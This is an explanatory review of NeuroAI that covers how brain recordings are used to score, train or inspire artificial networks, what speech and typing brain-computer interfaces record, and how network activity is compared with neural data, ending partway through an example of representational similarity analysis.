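# Can recordings of the brain inform the design or evaluation of artificial intelligence?

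## Brains, artificial networks and the routes between them

NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to build or evaluate artificial intelligence (AI), and uses AI models to explain the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly. A narrower question within NeuroAI is whether recordings of brain activity can help people design or evaluate AI systems. Recordings differ from general ideas about how brains work, and the evidence that each is useful also differs.

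*An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax* (Papale, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings from three areas of the visual cortex of macaque monkeys looking at photographs. According to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* (Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi, 2026), which reused the data, two monkeys saw more than 20,000 photographs, each for 200 milliseconds with 200 milliseconds of grey in between. Anyone can feed the same photographs to an artificial vision network and save the numbers it computes along the way. This gives two tables, one of brain recordings and one of network values, each with a row for every photograph. Much of the research on brain recordings and AI uses pairs of tables like these.

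### Neurons, cortex and the ventral stream

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another. A neuron receives chemical signals called neurotransmitters, mostly through branching arms called dendrites. Some of these chemicals push the cell towards firing and others hold it back. When it fires, a sharp electrical pulse called a spike runs down a long fibre, the axon, and makes the far end release neurotransmitters onto the next cells. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. The brain has 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025).

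A neuron's spikes look much alike, so experimenters usually count them and work with the firing rate, in spikes per second. Quanta's example is a maggot neuron that responds to stretching of the body. The neuron fires faster the further the body stretches, so its rate signals to the rest of the nervous system both whether the body is stretched and by how much. Even this simple cell has 130 inputs and 200 outputs.

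The cortex is the layered sheet of neurons on the outside of the brain. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (2012), DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust estimate that half of the monkey cortex deals with vision. That half includes the ventral stream, a chain of areas that supports object recognition and runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to edges in one small part of the view. Some neurons in IT respond to faces, others to chairs, and they keep responding when the object moves or turns. Damage to IT can leave an animal able to see but worse at telling complex objects apart. The whole chain processes an image in under 200 milliseconds.

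DiCarlo and colleagues describe that work geometrically. The firing rates of a thousand neurons in response to one photograph of a dog define a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. Photographs of the same dog from every angle and distance trace out a surface in that space, and photographs of a cat trace out another. In V1 the two surfaces are crumpled together like balled-up paper, and no flat boundary separates them. By IT they have become flatter and moved apart, so comparing a weighted sum of the firing rates with a threshold is enough to tell dog from cat. DiCarlo and colleagues call this untangling, and it rearranges the information from the eye without adding to it.

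### Layers, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a long calculation, organised into layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is often just a rule that turns negative numbers into zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation, which researchers comparing brains and networks treat as the counterpart of a firing rate. For our photograph of a dog, the inputs to the first layer are the brightness values of the pixels. Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces a score for every label the network can give. Most of the vision models discussed here are convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same small set of weights at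 every position in the image, so weights that detect an edge in one corner can detect the same kind of edge anywhere else.

The weights usually start as random numbers. During training, a program runs a labelled photograph through the network and computes a loss, L, which measures how far the output is from the right label. A procedure called backpropagation then works back from the output, layer by layer, and finds how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent uses the answer to nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

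w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After a great many photographs the labels come out mostly right. In most deployed systems the weights then stay as they are.

### What they share and where they differ

Brains and artificial networks both store what they learn in the strength of connections, and both process images in stages. Some evidence suggests that they also change in similar ways with training. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, compared three macaques that had learned to distinguish eight objects with three that had not. The median recording site in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex was 63% more selective for particular objects in the trained animals. When the researchers used gradient descent to train artificial models of the ventral stream on the same task, the models' internal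 activity shifted in a similar way. This similarity in the outcome of learning doesn't show how synapses change to produce it. The study also compared two small groups of animals, not the same animals before and after training.

Some differences between brains and artificial networks are large. A unit in a standard vision network outputs one number per photograph, while a neuron produces a train of spikes. Zador and colleagues note that the millisecond timing of those spikes can carry information that a firing rate discards. Only a small fraction of neurons are spiking at any moment, whereas a standard network performs nearly all of its computations for every input. According to Quanta Magazine, it also takes an artificial network of five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron.

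Signals in a standard vision network travel one way, from pixels to label. In the cortex, connections running back from higher areas to lower ones are at least as numerous as those running forward. Researchers disagree about how much this feedback matters for recognizing a dog at a glance. In 2012, DiCarlo and colleagues described rapid recognition as largely feedforward, but Kar et al. (2019) presented evidence that recurrent circuits, in which activity loops back, also contribute to it. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are even further from biology. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes them as lacking internal dynamics and any ability to tell time.

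Brains and artificial networks also learn differently. Backpropagation computes an error at the output and carries it back through every layer to adjust every weight. As far as neuroscientists can tell, a synapse changes only in response to local signals, which are the activity of the two cells it joins and some broadly released chemicals such as dopamine. Brains also learn continually. Zador and colleagues give the example of a physician who improves with each patient, whereas a deployed model does not learn more until its developers retrain it.

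A brain runs on about 20 watts. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to power a brain for some 285,000 years. They attribute the difference partly to hardware, since computers use most of their energy moving data between memory and processor, while synapses store and compute in the same place. The comparison is uneven because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain, and researchers who spoke to Quanta disagreed on whether to count that as training.

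### Ways to record a brain

No instrument captures every neuron at every moment, and each gives up something in space, in time or in coverage.

Electrodes inserted into brain tissue record spikes from single neurons, or from a few neurons near each tip, with timing finer than a millisecond. For the photograph experiment, Papale and colleagues used 15 Utah arrays, which are small grids of needle electrodes. The arrays took 30,000 samples a second but recorded only from the patches of V1, V4 and IT where they were implanted.

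Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses strips or grids of electrodes laid on the surface of the cortex, usually in people with epilepsy whom doctors are assessing for surgery. It records activity with precise timing, but each electrode picks up the combined activity of a large population of neurons, spread over several cubic millimetres according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*.

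Calcium imaging uses a microscope to film changes in calcium, which rises inside neurons when they spike. Modern versions can follow hundreds of cells at once, according to *Analyzing the brain’s dynamic response to targeted stimulation using generative modeling*. The method can show exactly which cell was active, but the light signal lags behind the spikes and blurs their timing.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity, across the whole brain without surgery. *The time-evolving epileptic brain network* reports that techniques of this kind have a spatial resolution of a few millimetres and a temporal resolution on the order of seconds.

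Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure the electric and magnetic fields that groups of neurons produce, using sensors outside the skull. Both can time neural activity to the millisecond but locate it only to within millimetres or centimetres. MEG locates it somewhat more precisely than EEG.

When a person or animal sees a picture of a dog for a fifth of a second, the recording instrument determines which parts of the brain's response can be compared with an artificial network. Electrodes can follow the response as it reaches V1 and then IT. An fMRI scanner produces one number for each small block of cortex, several seconds late, but it can record from humans and cover every visual area in one session.

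### Four routes from the brain to AI

**Scoring a network.** Here the network stays exactly as its builders left it, and the recordings serve as a test. The researcher takes the network's activations for some of the photographs and fits an encoding model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the firing rate at each electrode:

predicted rate = β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + βₙaₙ + c

The β's are estimated from one set of photographs and tested on others. The network's neural predictivity is how well the predictions match the held-out responses. A monkey's neurons never respond to the same picture in quite the same way twice, so the experimenters showed 100 of the photographs 30 times each to correct the score for noise.

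Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared convolutional networks with responses at 168 recording sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex to 5,760 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects. Among thousands of small networks, those that were better at naming an object's category also predicted IT responses better (a correlation of 0.78 among networks optimised for the naming task). A larger network, built to perform the task better, predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model, although it was not trained on neural data. A hypothetical model with perfect category information did markedly worse, so the network had captured more about IT than the category labels alone.

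That result is about the cortex. Applying it to AI requires the reverse inference, from a high score for predicting IT to a better network, and the same experiment gives a reason for caution. Networks chosen for their performance predicted IT as well as those chosen for predicting it, but the latter performed less well.

Researchers can also score each layer of a network separately. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that early layers of a convolutional network best predicted V1 and V2, middle layers V4, and deep layers IT.

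**Training a network.** The recordings can instead go into the loss, so that the network pays a price for failing to resemble the monkey:

L = L(task) + λ · L(neural)

The first term trains the network to output the label "dog". The second trains it to produce internal activity that matches the recorded response to the same photograph, and λ sets the weight of this second term. For vision networks, adding such a term is sometimes called neural regularisation. A related practice, brain-tuning, further trains a pretrained speech or language model to predict brain recordings.

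In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) recorded from IT in six macaques and adjusted a vision network to match the recordings more closely. As the network became more IT-like, its pattern of mistakes became more like that of people. It also held up better against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. The gains carried over to images of a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the photographs shown to the monkeys, which seriously limits the prospect of using a modest set of recordings to make a network more robust in general.

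A digital twin is a network trained to reproduce the activity of a particular brain or brain area. Given a photograph, for example, it predicts the firing rate of every recorded neuron, and it doesn't need a label for what the photograph shows. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. A shared core turns the image into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron weights those features to predict its response, sometimes with the animal's eye position or pupil size as extra inputs. Training fits the core and readouts together, whereas an encoding model used for scoring fits only the weighted sum and leaves the underlying network unchanged.

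A digital twin helps AI only indirectly. Mineault and colleagues propose that researchers analyse the twin to learn how the visual system copes with odd or misleading images, and then build what they learn into AI systems. The most extreme form of this approach is whole-brain emulation, a simulation of an entire brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour.

Engineers can **borrow a design** from the brain without using any recordings. The layered structure of convolutional networks goes back to experiments on the visual cortex of cats, but an engineer who builds one today doesn't need the data from those experiments. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023) traces how vision systems in this lineage, once they had faster computers and larger collections of images, came close to human accuracy from 2012 onwards and became the leading models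 of the ventral stream at nearly the same time. This history supports borrowing the idea, but it provides little evidence about the value of recordings, since the systems were trained on labelled images. It is also hard to separate the contribution of biology from that of computers and data.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), Ankit Patel of Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University argued that building powerful AI no longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. He also suggested assembling enormous maps from stimuli to neural responses and using them to pretrain vision systems. This is compatible with his first argument, which was about borrowing designs from the brain rather than training on recordings of it.

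### AI as a tool for reading brain data

Much work combines brain research and AI without following any of these routes. For instance, laboratories use a program called DeepLabCut to track how animals move on video. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* notes that people often exclude such uses from the term "NeuroAI", since they are no different in kind from applying AI to any other subject, such as protein folding.

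Ciferri and colleagues used AI to read a monkey's brain activity. They trained a small network to work out from 200 milliseconds of recorded activity which photograph the monkey had been looking at. At its best, the network chose correctly 70% of the time from the 100 photographs held back for testing. They then passed its output to an existing image generator, which drew a plausible version of the scene. This study is easier to confuse with the others because it involves both brain recordings and artificial networks, but it neither changed the large pretrained networks nor evaluated them against the cortex.

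A brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech in real time, uses AI in this same way. A better decoder helps the person who depends on the BCI, but it is not evidence that neuroscience has improved AI. To provide that evidence, someone would have to use the device's recordings to score a network, train one or build a twin.

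## What brain-computer interfaces record and how much information it carries

Engineers build brain-computer interfaces to help the people who use them, but the devices also produce months or years of recordings from inside a human brain, which NeuroAI researchers rarely get. How useful those recordings could be for AI depends first on what they contain.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes T15, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. He can no longer speak intelligibly. In 2023 surgeons placed four 64-electrode Utah arrays in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. By mid-2025 he had used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present.

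### From voltage to words

Each of T15's electrodes measures the voltage at its tip 30,000 times a second. Software filters out the slow changes and counts a spike whenever the voltage drops by more than 4.5 times the electrode's typical fluctuation. It also measures the power of the remaining fast signal, which rises when nearby neurons are more active.

Every 20 milliseconds the system adds up the spikes and averages the power at each electrode. This gives the decoder, a transformer, two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all. Every 80 milliseconds the decoder outputs a probability for each of the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English, for silence, and for a "blank" that means no new sound.

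Nobody can mark when T15 meant to produce each sound, so the researchers trained this network with a loss that needs only the correct sequence of phonemes and allows for any timing. The signals also shift from day to day, so the network learns a separate correction for each day and keeps training in the background as he talks.

A language model then turns the phonemes into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. If the decoder can't tell "pay" from "bay", the language model can usually pick the right word from the rest of the sentence. Words appear on the screen as T15 attempts to say them. When he stops, the system reprocesses the whole utterance and a large language model ranks the candidate sentences, which typically takes just under two seconds.

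The language model removes many errors but makes the remaining ones harder to notice. One output that T15 marked as wrong contained the grammatical phrase "the premium waters for the anna doll". Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech BCIs, that when a decoder targets words or meanings, the language model can outweigh the neural evidence.

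### The leading results

Decoding imagined handwriting produced the first big jump in speed. Willett and colleagues asked a man with a spinal cord injury to imagine writing with a pen, and decoded 26 letters and five other symbols at 90 characters a minute, according to *An EEG dataset for handwriting imagery decoding of Chinese character strokes*. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that accuracy was 94% in real time and above 99% with autocorrection. Yang and colleagues later recognised 3,500 common Chinese characters with 86% accuracy.

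Speech is faster. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes one system that reached 62 words a minute but got 23.8% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and another that reached 78 words a minute with 25% wrong. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reports that T15's first decoder lowered the error rate to 2.5% and kept it there for more than eight months.

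His newer decoder gets 99.2% of words right when he repeats sentences from a screen. At home he averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about 6 with the head-controlled mouse he had used before. Natural conversation is about 160 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

The system was less accurate at home. Of 183,060 sentences, T15 rated 53.3% as exactly right without correction, corrected another 12.9%, and marked 26.1% as mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If errors were independent, the prompted test's 99.2% accuracy per word would leave more than 90% of such sentences perfect, so that test clearly overstates how well the system handled free conversation. Part of the gap comes from the older decoder he used for most of that time, and part from his switch to mouthing words silently,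 which was faster and less tiring but harder to decode.

In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two people with paralysis attempted the finger movements of typing on an ordinary keyboard. One reached 110 characters (22 words) a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. The other reached 47 characters a minute, according to Nature Asia (2026).

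In the newest result, a Shanghai team gave a woman with ALS two wireless implants in September 2026, one of them to pick up the tones that distinguish Mandarin words. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that the system decodes her attempted speech at about 80 characters a minute with over 95% accuracy, and her silent speech at about 110 with over 90%. Each Chinese character stands for a whole syllable, so 80 characters a minute is much faster than 80 English letters a minute.

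### The information transfer rate

Letters, words and cursor clicks need a common unit before anyone can compare them. BCI researchers use the information transfer rate, in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a user chooses among N options and the decoder gets a fraction P of the choices right, then

bits per selection = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

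The first term is the information a perfect decoder would deliver. The other two terms are zero or negative, and they reduce that amount by the uncertainty that errors leave about what the user meant. The result is log₂N when P = 1 and zero when P = 1/N, which is the accuracy of random guessing.

For handwriting, N is 31 and P is 0.94:

log₂31 = 4.95

0.94 × log₂0.94 = −0.08

0.06 × log₂(0.06/30) = −0.54

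The total is about 4.33 bits per character. At 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 a second, the rate is about 6.5 bits per second.

The formula assumes that every option is equally likely and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. English doesn't meet the first assumption, since "e" is far more common than "q" and the letter after "q" is almost always "u". Autocorrection uses these patterns to fix errors. Increasing P from 0.94 to 0.99 raises the calculated handwriting rate to 7.2 bits per second, even though the electrodes have recorded no more information.

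The choice of N matters even more for speech. If we treat each word as a choice among 125,000, T15's silent speech in prompted tests (49.7 words a minute, 96.5% correct) carries about 13.4 bits per second. With a 50-word vocabulary, the same speed would give at most 4.7 bits per second.

### Comparing the methods

Mineault and colleagues collected published rates for each method of recording from people. The table gives their figures, along with two 2026 results calculated from speeds reported by Card and colleagues and by Jude and colleagues. The typing figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the decoder identified 30 equally likely finger movements without error.

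| Recording method | What the decoder identified | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex | Speech | 8.69 and 13.33 |
| | Silent speech (2026) | 13.4 |
| | Typing (2026) | at most 9.0 |
| | Cursor movements | 8.00 |
| | Handwriting | 6.56 |
| fMRI | Text | 6.95 |
| | Images seen | 3.24 |
| EEG | Spelling, with flickering targets | 16.86 |
| | Spelling, without them | 1.31 |
| MEG | Flickering targets | 4.53 |
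| | Spelling | 1.31 |
| Light through the skull | Images seen | 0.55 |
| | Choice among three options | 0.078 |
| Functional ultrasound | Intended movement | 0.087 |

The highest figure comes from EEG, one of the cheapest methods, and it is misleading. In that kind of experiment, each target on a screen flickers at its own frequency, and the visual cortex follows the flicker of whichever target the person looks at. The electrodes in effect detect where the eyes are pointing, so Mineault and colleagues consider such recordings less relevant to training AI. The ultrasound figure understates the method's potential because it comes from a very small volume of brain, and in theory the method could cover thousands of times more.

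The roadmap compares these rates with two benchmarks, 10 bits per second for a wide range of overt behaviour and 39 for speech. The best implants match the first and reach about a third of the second. But speech is itself overt behaviour, so the two benchmarks can't measure the same thing.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains how Zheng and Meister arrived at the lower number. They estimate how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. For typing, they multiply the characters typed per second by the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable each character is. How hard a person presses the keys doesn't count. The comparison is therefore too favorable to BCIs, because researchers usually calculate BCI rates as if all symbols were equally likely. If each handwritten character carried 2 bits in context, for example, the BCI that decodes imagined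 handwriting would deliver 3 bits per second instead of 6.5.

### Why a decoding rate is not the information in the brain

The rates in the table depend partly on the task, so they don't measure how much information the brain could provide. With the same electrodes in the same cortex, T15 selected targets with a cursor at 2.90 bits per second on a grid of 14 by 14 small squares, but at only 1.67 bits per second on a grid of 6 by 6 larger squares.

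Practice also increases the typing rate. The faster of the two typists began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 over later sessions, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. The decoder's design stayed fixed and its accuracy held steady, so the increase came from his getting better at typing with fingers he couldn't move.

A decoder takes in far more data than it puts out. T15's 256 electrodes take about 7.7 million voltage readings a second. The software reduces them to 25,600 numbers, and the decoder and language model reduce those to roughly one word. Much of the discarded data is noise or repetition, but some may carry information the decoder doesn't use. Jiang lists errors, fatigue, attention, and words that a person considered but didn't say. Typing speed doesn't measure how much of this information the recordings contain,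 though a researcher who wanted to train an AI system on how people reach decisions might care more about it than about the final word.

A low output rate also doesn't prove that the brain holds a faster stream of thoughts that a better interface could read. Jiang gives the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube, who makes only a few choices a second. Each turn also involves grip, joint movements and constant correction by touch, but the spinal cord, the hand and the cube itself handle much of that. Extra electrodes could let an interface read the choices more reliably without making the person choose any faster. Jiang accepts that a faster internal stream of plans might exist, and treats its size as an open empirical question.

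Another measure counts the data recorded, regardless of what can be decoded from it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) multiplies the number of neurons recorded at once by the time resolution, capped at 200 readings a second. For all 86 billion neurons in a human brain, that comes to about 17 trillion readings a second. This is an upper limit, and the readings overlap so heavily that the information in them must be far smaller. The true information rate for any brain area lies somewhere between this limit and the decoding rate, but that range is too wide to help much in judging the value of recordings for AI.

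### More neurons, but few people

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown exponentially. In 2011, Stevenson and Kording estimated that it doubled every 7.4 years (*Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, 2021). Mineault and colleagues added newer studies and found a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging. At these rates, a tenfold increase takes about 17 years with electrodes and just over 5 with imaging. They expect electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to be common by 2035, and imaging to reach 10 million neurons.

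It is easy to read too much into these curves. Imaging records more neurons but with worse timing, more noise or less depth, and *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) points out that "recording from N neurons" now means different things in different experiments. Even if the electrode trend held, going from 10,000 neurons in 2035 to every neuron in a human brain would take about 120 years.

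The trend also describes the largest laboratory recordings, and clinical implants lag well behind. T15 has 256 electrodes. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* found only 15 studies of communication with electrodes inside the cortex, covering 29 cases. These cases may represent fewer than 29 people, since Tu (2026) notes in a review of implant safety that the groups in different studies sometimes overlap.

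One heavy user can still generate a lot of data. T15's 3,800 hours on 256 electrodes come to nearly a million electrode-hours, though some of them were idle. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues counted about 3.3 million neuron-hours of animal recordings in public archives. An electrode-hour isn't equivalent to a neuron-hour, but the comparison suggests that a few hundred home users could soon produce more data than the laboratories.

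They would produce a narrow range of data. T15's electrodes cover four small patches of motor and premotor cortex, where recordings are useful for working out what he is trying to say but not for learning how he recognises objects. Scoring or training a vision network requires recordings from the ventral stream, which still come mostly from animals, as do the recordings used to build the most detailed models of brain activity.

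The signals also drift as electrodes shift slightly and nearby neurons stop firing. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* notes that signals from electrodes on the surface of the brain should drift less, because each electrode averages over many neurons. In T15's implant, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes after 19 months, and the broad pattern of activity during speech stayed similar, but the decoder still needed constant retraining. Khajehnejad and colleagues add that decoders transfer poorly from one person to another, which makes it harder to pool many users' recordings into one large training set.

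### Implants in 2026

In March 2026, China's regulator approved NEO, an implant made by Neuracle, for ordinary medical use. *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Alexander and Chu, 2026) describes it as the first invasive BCI in the world to receive such approval. Another Chinese device, Beinao-1, rests on the surface of the brain. Its developers expect to finish enrolling trial participants this year and apply for registration in 2027, according to *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (China Daily, 2026), and the government plans pilots in leading hospitals by then.

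American companies are pursuing several designs. Neuralink inserts flexible threads into the cortex, and Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the brain's surface. Synchron passes its electrodes through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but weakens the signal. Blackrock Neurotech makes the Utah arrays that T15 uses. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device, a woman with motor neuron disease, had answered open questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. US regulators have allowed that study under an exemption for experimental devices, which permits research but not sale.

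Some of these companies want to do more than restore lost abilities. Neuralink talks about raising the bandwidth between humans and machines until people achieve "symbiosis" with AI. Jiang doubts that the gains would keep growing with the number of electrodes, and repeats a half-joking prediction from Zheng and Meister that talking through a Neuralink device might be about as fast as a phone call.

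Whether that aim succeeds is a separate question from whether brain recordings improve AI. T15 already communicates with the help of a large language model. His recordings trained the phoneme decoder that supplies the model's input, but they did not improve the model's English.

### Who may use the recordings

The researchers in T15's trial save the data from every session and use it to train later speech decoders. From his private conversations, they use only sentences he has confirmed as correct for training. He can also stop the recording by switching on a privacy mode. He gave written consent to take part, and ethics boards supervise the small team that runs the study.

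Commercial devices will make this harder. A company could use the same recordings to repair one customer's decoder, to build a better decoder for everyone, or to train an AI system with no medical purpose. A customer's agreement to the first use does not clearly mean agreement to the last. Deleting the recordings later would not by itself remove what a network had learned from them. A person who depends on an implant to speak is in a weak position to refuse new terms.

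The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, addressed what it calls neuro-AI infrastructures in a statement on 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. These are the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices through which organisations collect neural data and reuse it to build AI-powered products. The group argues that rules protecting each individual's data are too narrow for these systems, and asks for policy that covers the whole chain from data collection to product, across several areas of regulation. It also says that safeguards should be proportionate to what the technology can do now and to what it may plausibly do later. Decoders now mostly recover attempted speech and movement, but Jiang expects them to reach further into words that people imagine or suppress, and argues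 that nothing should count as a person's expression until that person has confirmed it.

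## How a network's activity is compared with a brain's

Researchers calculate a score for how similar a network's activity is to recordings of the brain, because they can't check the resemblance directly. Alex Williams writes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that well over 30 methods are in use. Most studies use either linear regression or a method called representational similarity analysis, according to *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design* (Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues, 2024).

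### Two tables and a fitted map

Many published scores rest on recordings from two macaques. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment. The paper launched a public platform of the same name, which ranks models by neural predictivity and likeness to primate behaviour. The monkeys watched 2,560 greyscale images of objects pasted onto natural backgrounds. Each image appeared about 50 times, for 100 milliseconds each time. The researchers averaged the firing rate at each recording site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image came on. For IT cortex, this gives a table with 2,560 rows, one per image, and 168 columns, one per site.

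The network's table has the same rows, with one column for each unit in one layer. A layer can have many units. For example, a convolutional layer that applies 256 sets of weights at each of 13 × 13 positions has 43,264.

Networks have many layers, so researchers have to choose which one to compare with IT. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision networks with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. They tried up to 15 layers of each network, kept the one that scored best on 1,000 training videos, and reported its score on 102 others. Choosing the layer on the test videos would have inflated the result, because the highest of 15 noisy scores is partly due to luck. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) used the same data to choose layers and to report their scores, though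 the researchers then checked their results against recordings that Brain-Score keeps private.

The next step is to fit an encoding model, and the usual choice is ridge regression. For each recording site, it finds the weights β and constant c that make this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − c − Σⱼ βⱼaᵢⱼ)² + α Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the site's response to image i, and aᵢⱼ is the activation of unit j for that image. The first part of the total is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, and α sets its strength.

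The penalty matters because there are usually more features than stimuli. Höfling and colleagues compressed each layer to 5,919 features, still almost six times the number of training videos. With that many weights, ordinary regression can typically fit the training responses, including their noise, perfectly in infinitely many ways, and most of those solutions predict new responses badly.

Suppose there is only one training image, for which two units each have an activation of 1 and a neuron fires 10 spikes a second. Leaving out the constant, the weights (5, 5), (10, 0) and (1000, −990) all predict the neuron's response exactly. If a similar image produces activations of 1.1 and 1.0, the three predictions are 10.5, 11 and 110. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, which rules out the third solution. With α = 0.5, it gives weights of (4, 4), which predict 8 for the first image and 8.4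 for the second. These weights are less accurate on the training image but avoid an extreme prediction for the new one.

Researchers choose α using the training data alone. Höfling and colleagues tried 19 values from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹, repeatedly leaving out one video and checking how well a fit to the others predicted it. Schrimpf and colleagues had found plain regression slow and unreliable with so many units, so they instead used partial least squares, which reduces the features to a few combinations (25 in their case) that vary with the neural responses.

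The last step is to score the predictions for the held-out stimuli. Schrimpf and colleagues calculate the correlation between predicted and measured responses at each site, take the median across sites, and average over several ways of dividing the images into training and test sets. Höfling and colleagues report R², the share of variance the predictions explain. Predictions that are always double the true response have a perfect correlation but a poor R².

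### Correcting for noise

Even a perfect model of a neuron can't predict its random variation, so a raw correlation understates how good the model is. The standard correction starts by splitting each measurement into a repeatable part and noise. Let the neuron's measured response be y = s + e, where s is repeatable and e is noise, and let the model's prediction be m = t + u in the same way. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, it adds nothing to the covariance between m and y, but it does increase their variances:

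raw correlation = Cov(t, s) / √(Var(m) · Var(y))

The correlation between the repeatable parts is what we want:

corrected correlation = Cov(t, s) / √(Var(t) · Var(s))

A measurement's reliability is the share of its variance that is repeatable, so it is Var(s)/Var(y) for the neuron and Var(t)/Var(m) for the model. Dividing one equation by the other gives

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(model reliability × neuron reliability)

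To estimate the neuron's reliability, researchers split the repeated presentations of each image into two halves, average the responses within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. These averages are noisier than the full average because each uses only half the repeats. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by converting a correlation of h between the halves into a reliability of 2h/(1 + h) for the full average. If h is 0.47, the reliability is 0.64.

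A standard vision network produces the same activations every time it processes an image, so its reliability is 1. If the raw correlation is 0.50, then

corrected correlation = 0.50 / √(1 × 0.64) = 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

The 0.80 is the noise ceiling, the highest raw correlation any model could be expected to reach with this neuron. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the same ceiling, the square root of the ratio of signal variance to total variance.

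Some benchmarks then square the corrected score. An example on Brain-Score's code page has a raw score of 0.225 and a ceiling of 0.816. Dividing the first by the second and squaring the result gives the final score of 0.076. Squaring our 0.625 would give 0.39. The same fit could therefore appear in different papers as 0.50, 0.625 or 0.39, so it is risky to compare scores across papers without checking which one each reports.

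For noisy neurons, the correction is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated reliability. A raw correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.50 if the reliability is 0.04, but 0.71 if it is 0.02, and distinguishing those reliabilities takes many repeats. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, note that researchers have proposed many corrections without agreeing on which is least biased.

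Researchers can instead use another person's brain as the benchmark. Höfling and colleagues predicted each person's brain activity from the average of the other nine people's, which gives a generous estimate of how well one brain can predict another. They also compared people in pairs, which gives a lower estimate. If a network matches a person's brain as well as another person's brain does, it is about as similar as this kind of test can show.

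### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests, without a fitted map, whether images that produce similar responses in the brain also produce similar activations in the network. In a simple example, the images show a dog, a cat, a bus and a car, and the brain has two neurons. One neuron responds to animals, and the other responds more weakly to things that are large for their kind (the dog and the bus). Network A has a unit for each property, but its size unit is far more active than its animal unit. Network B has only an animal unit.

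| | Dog | Cat | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
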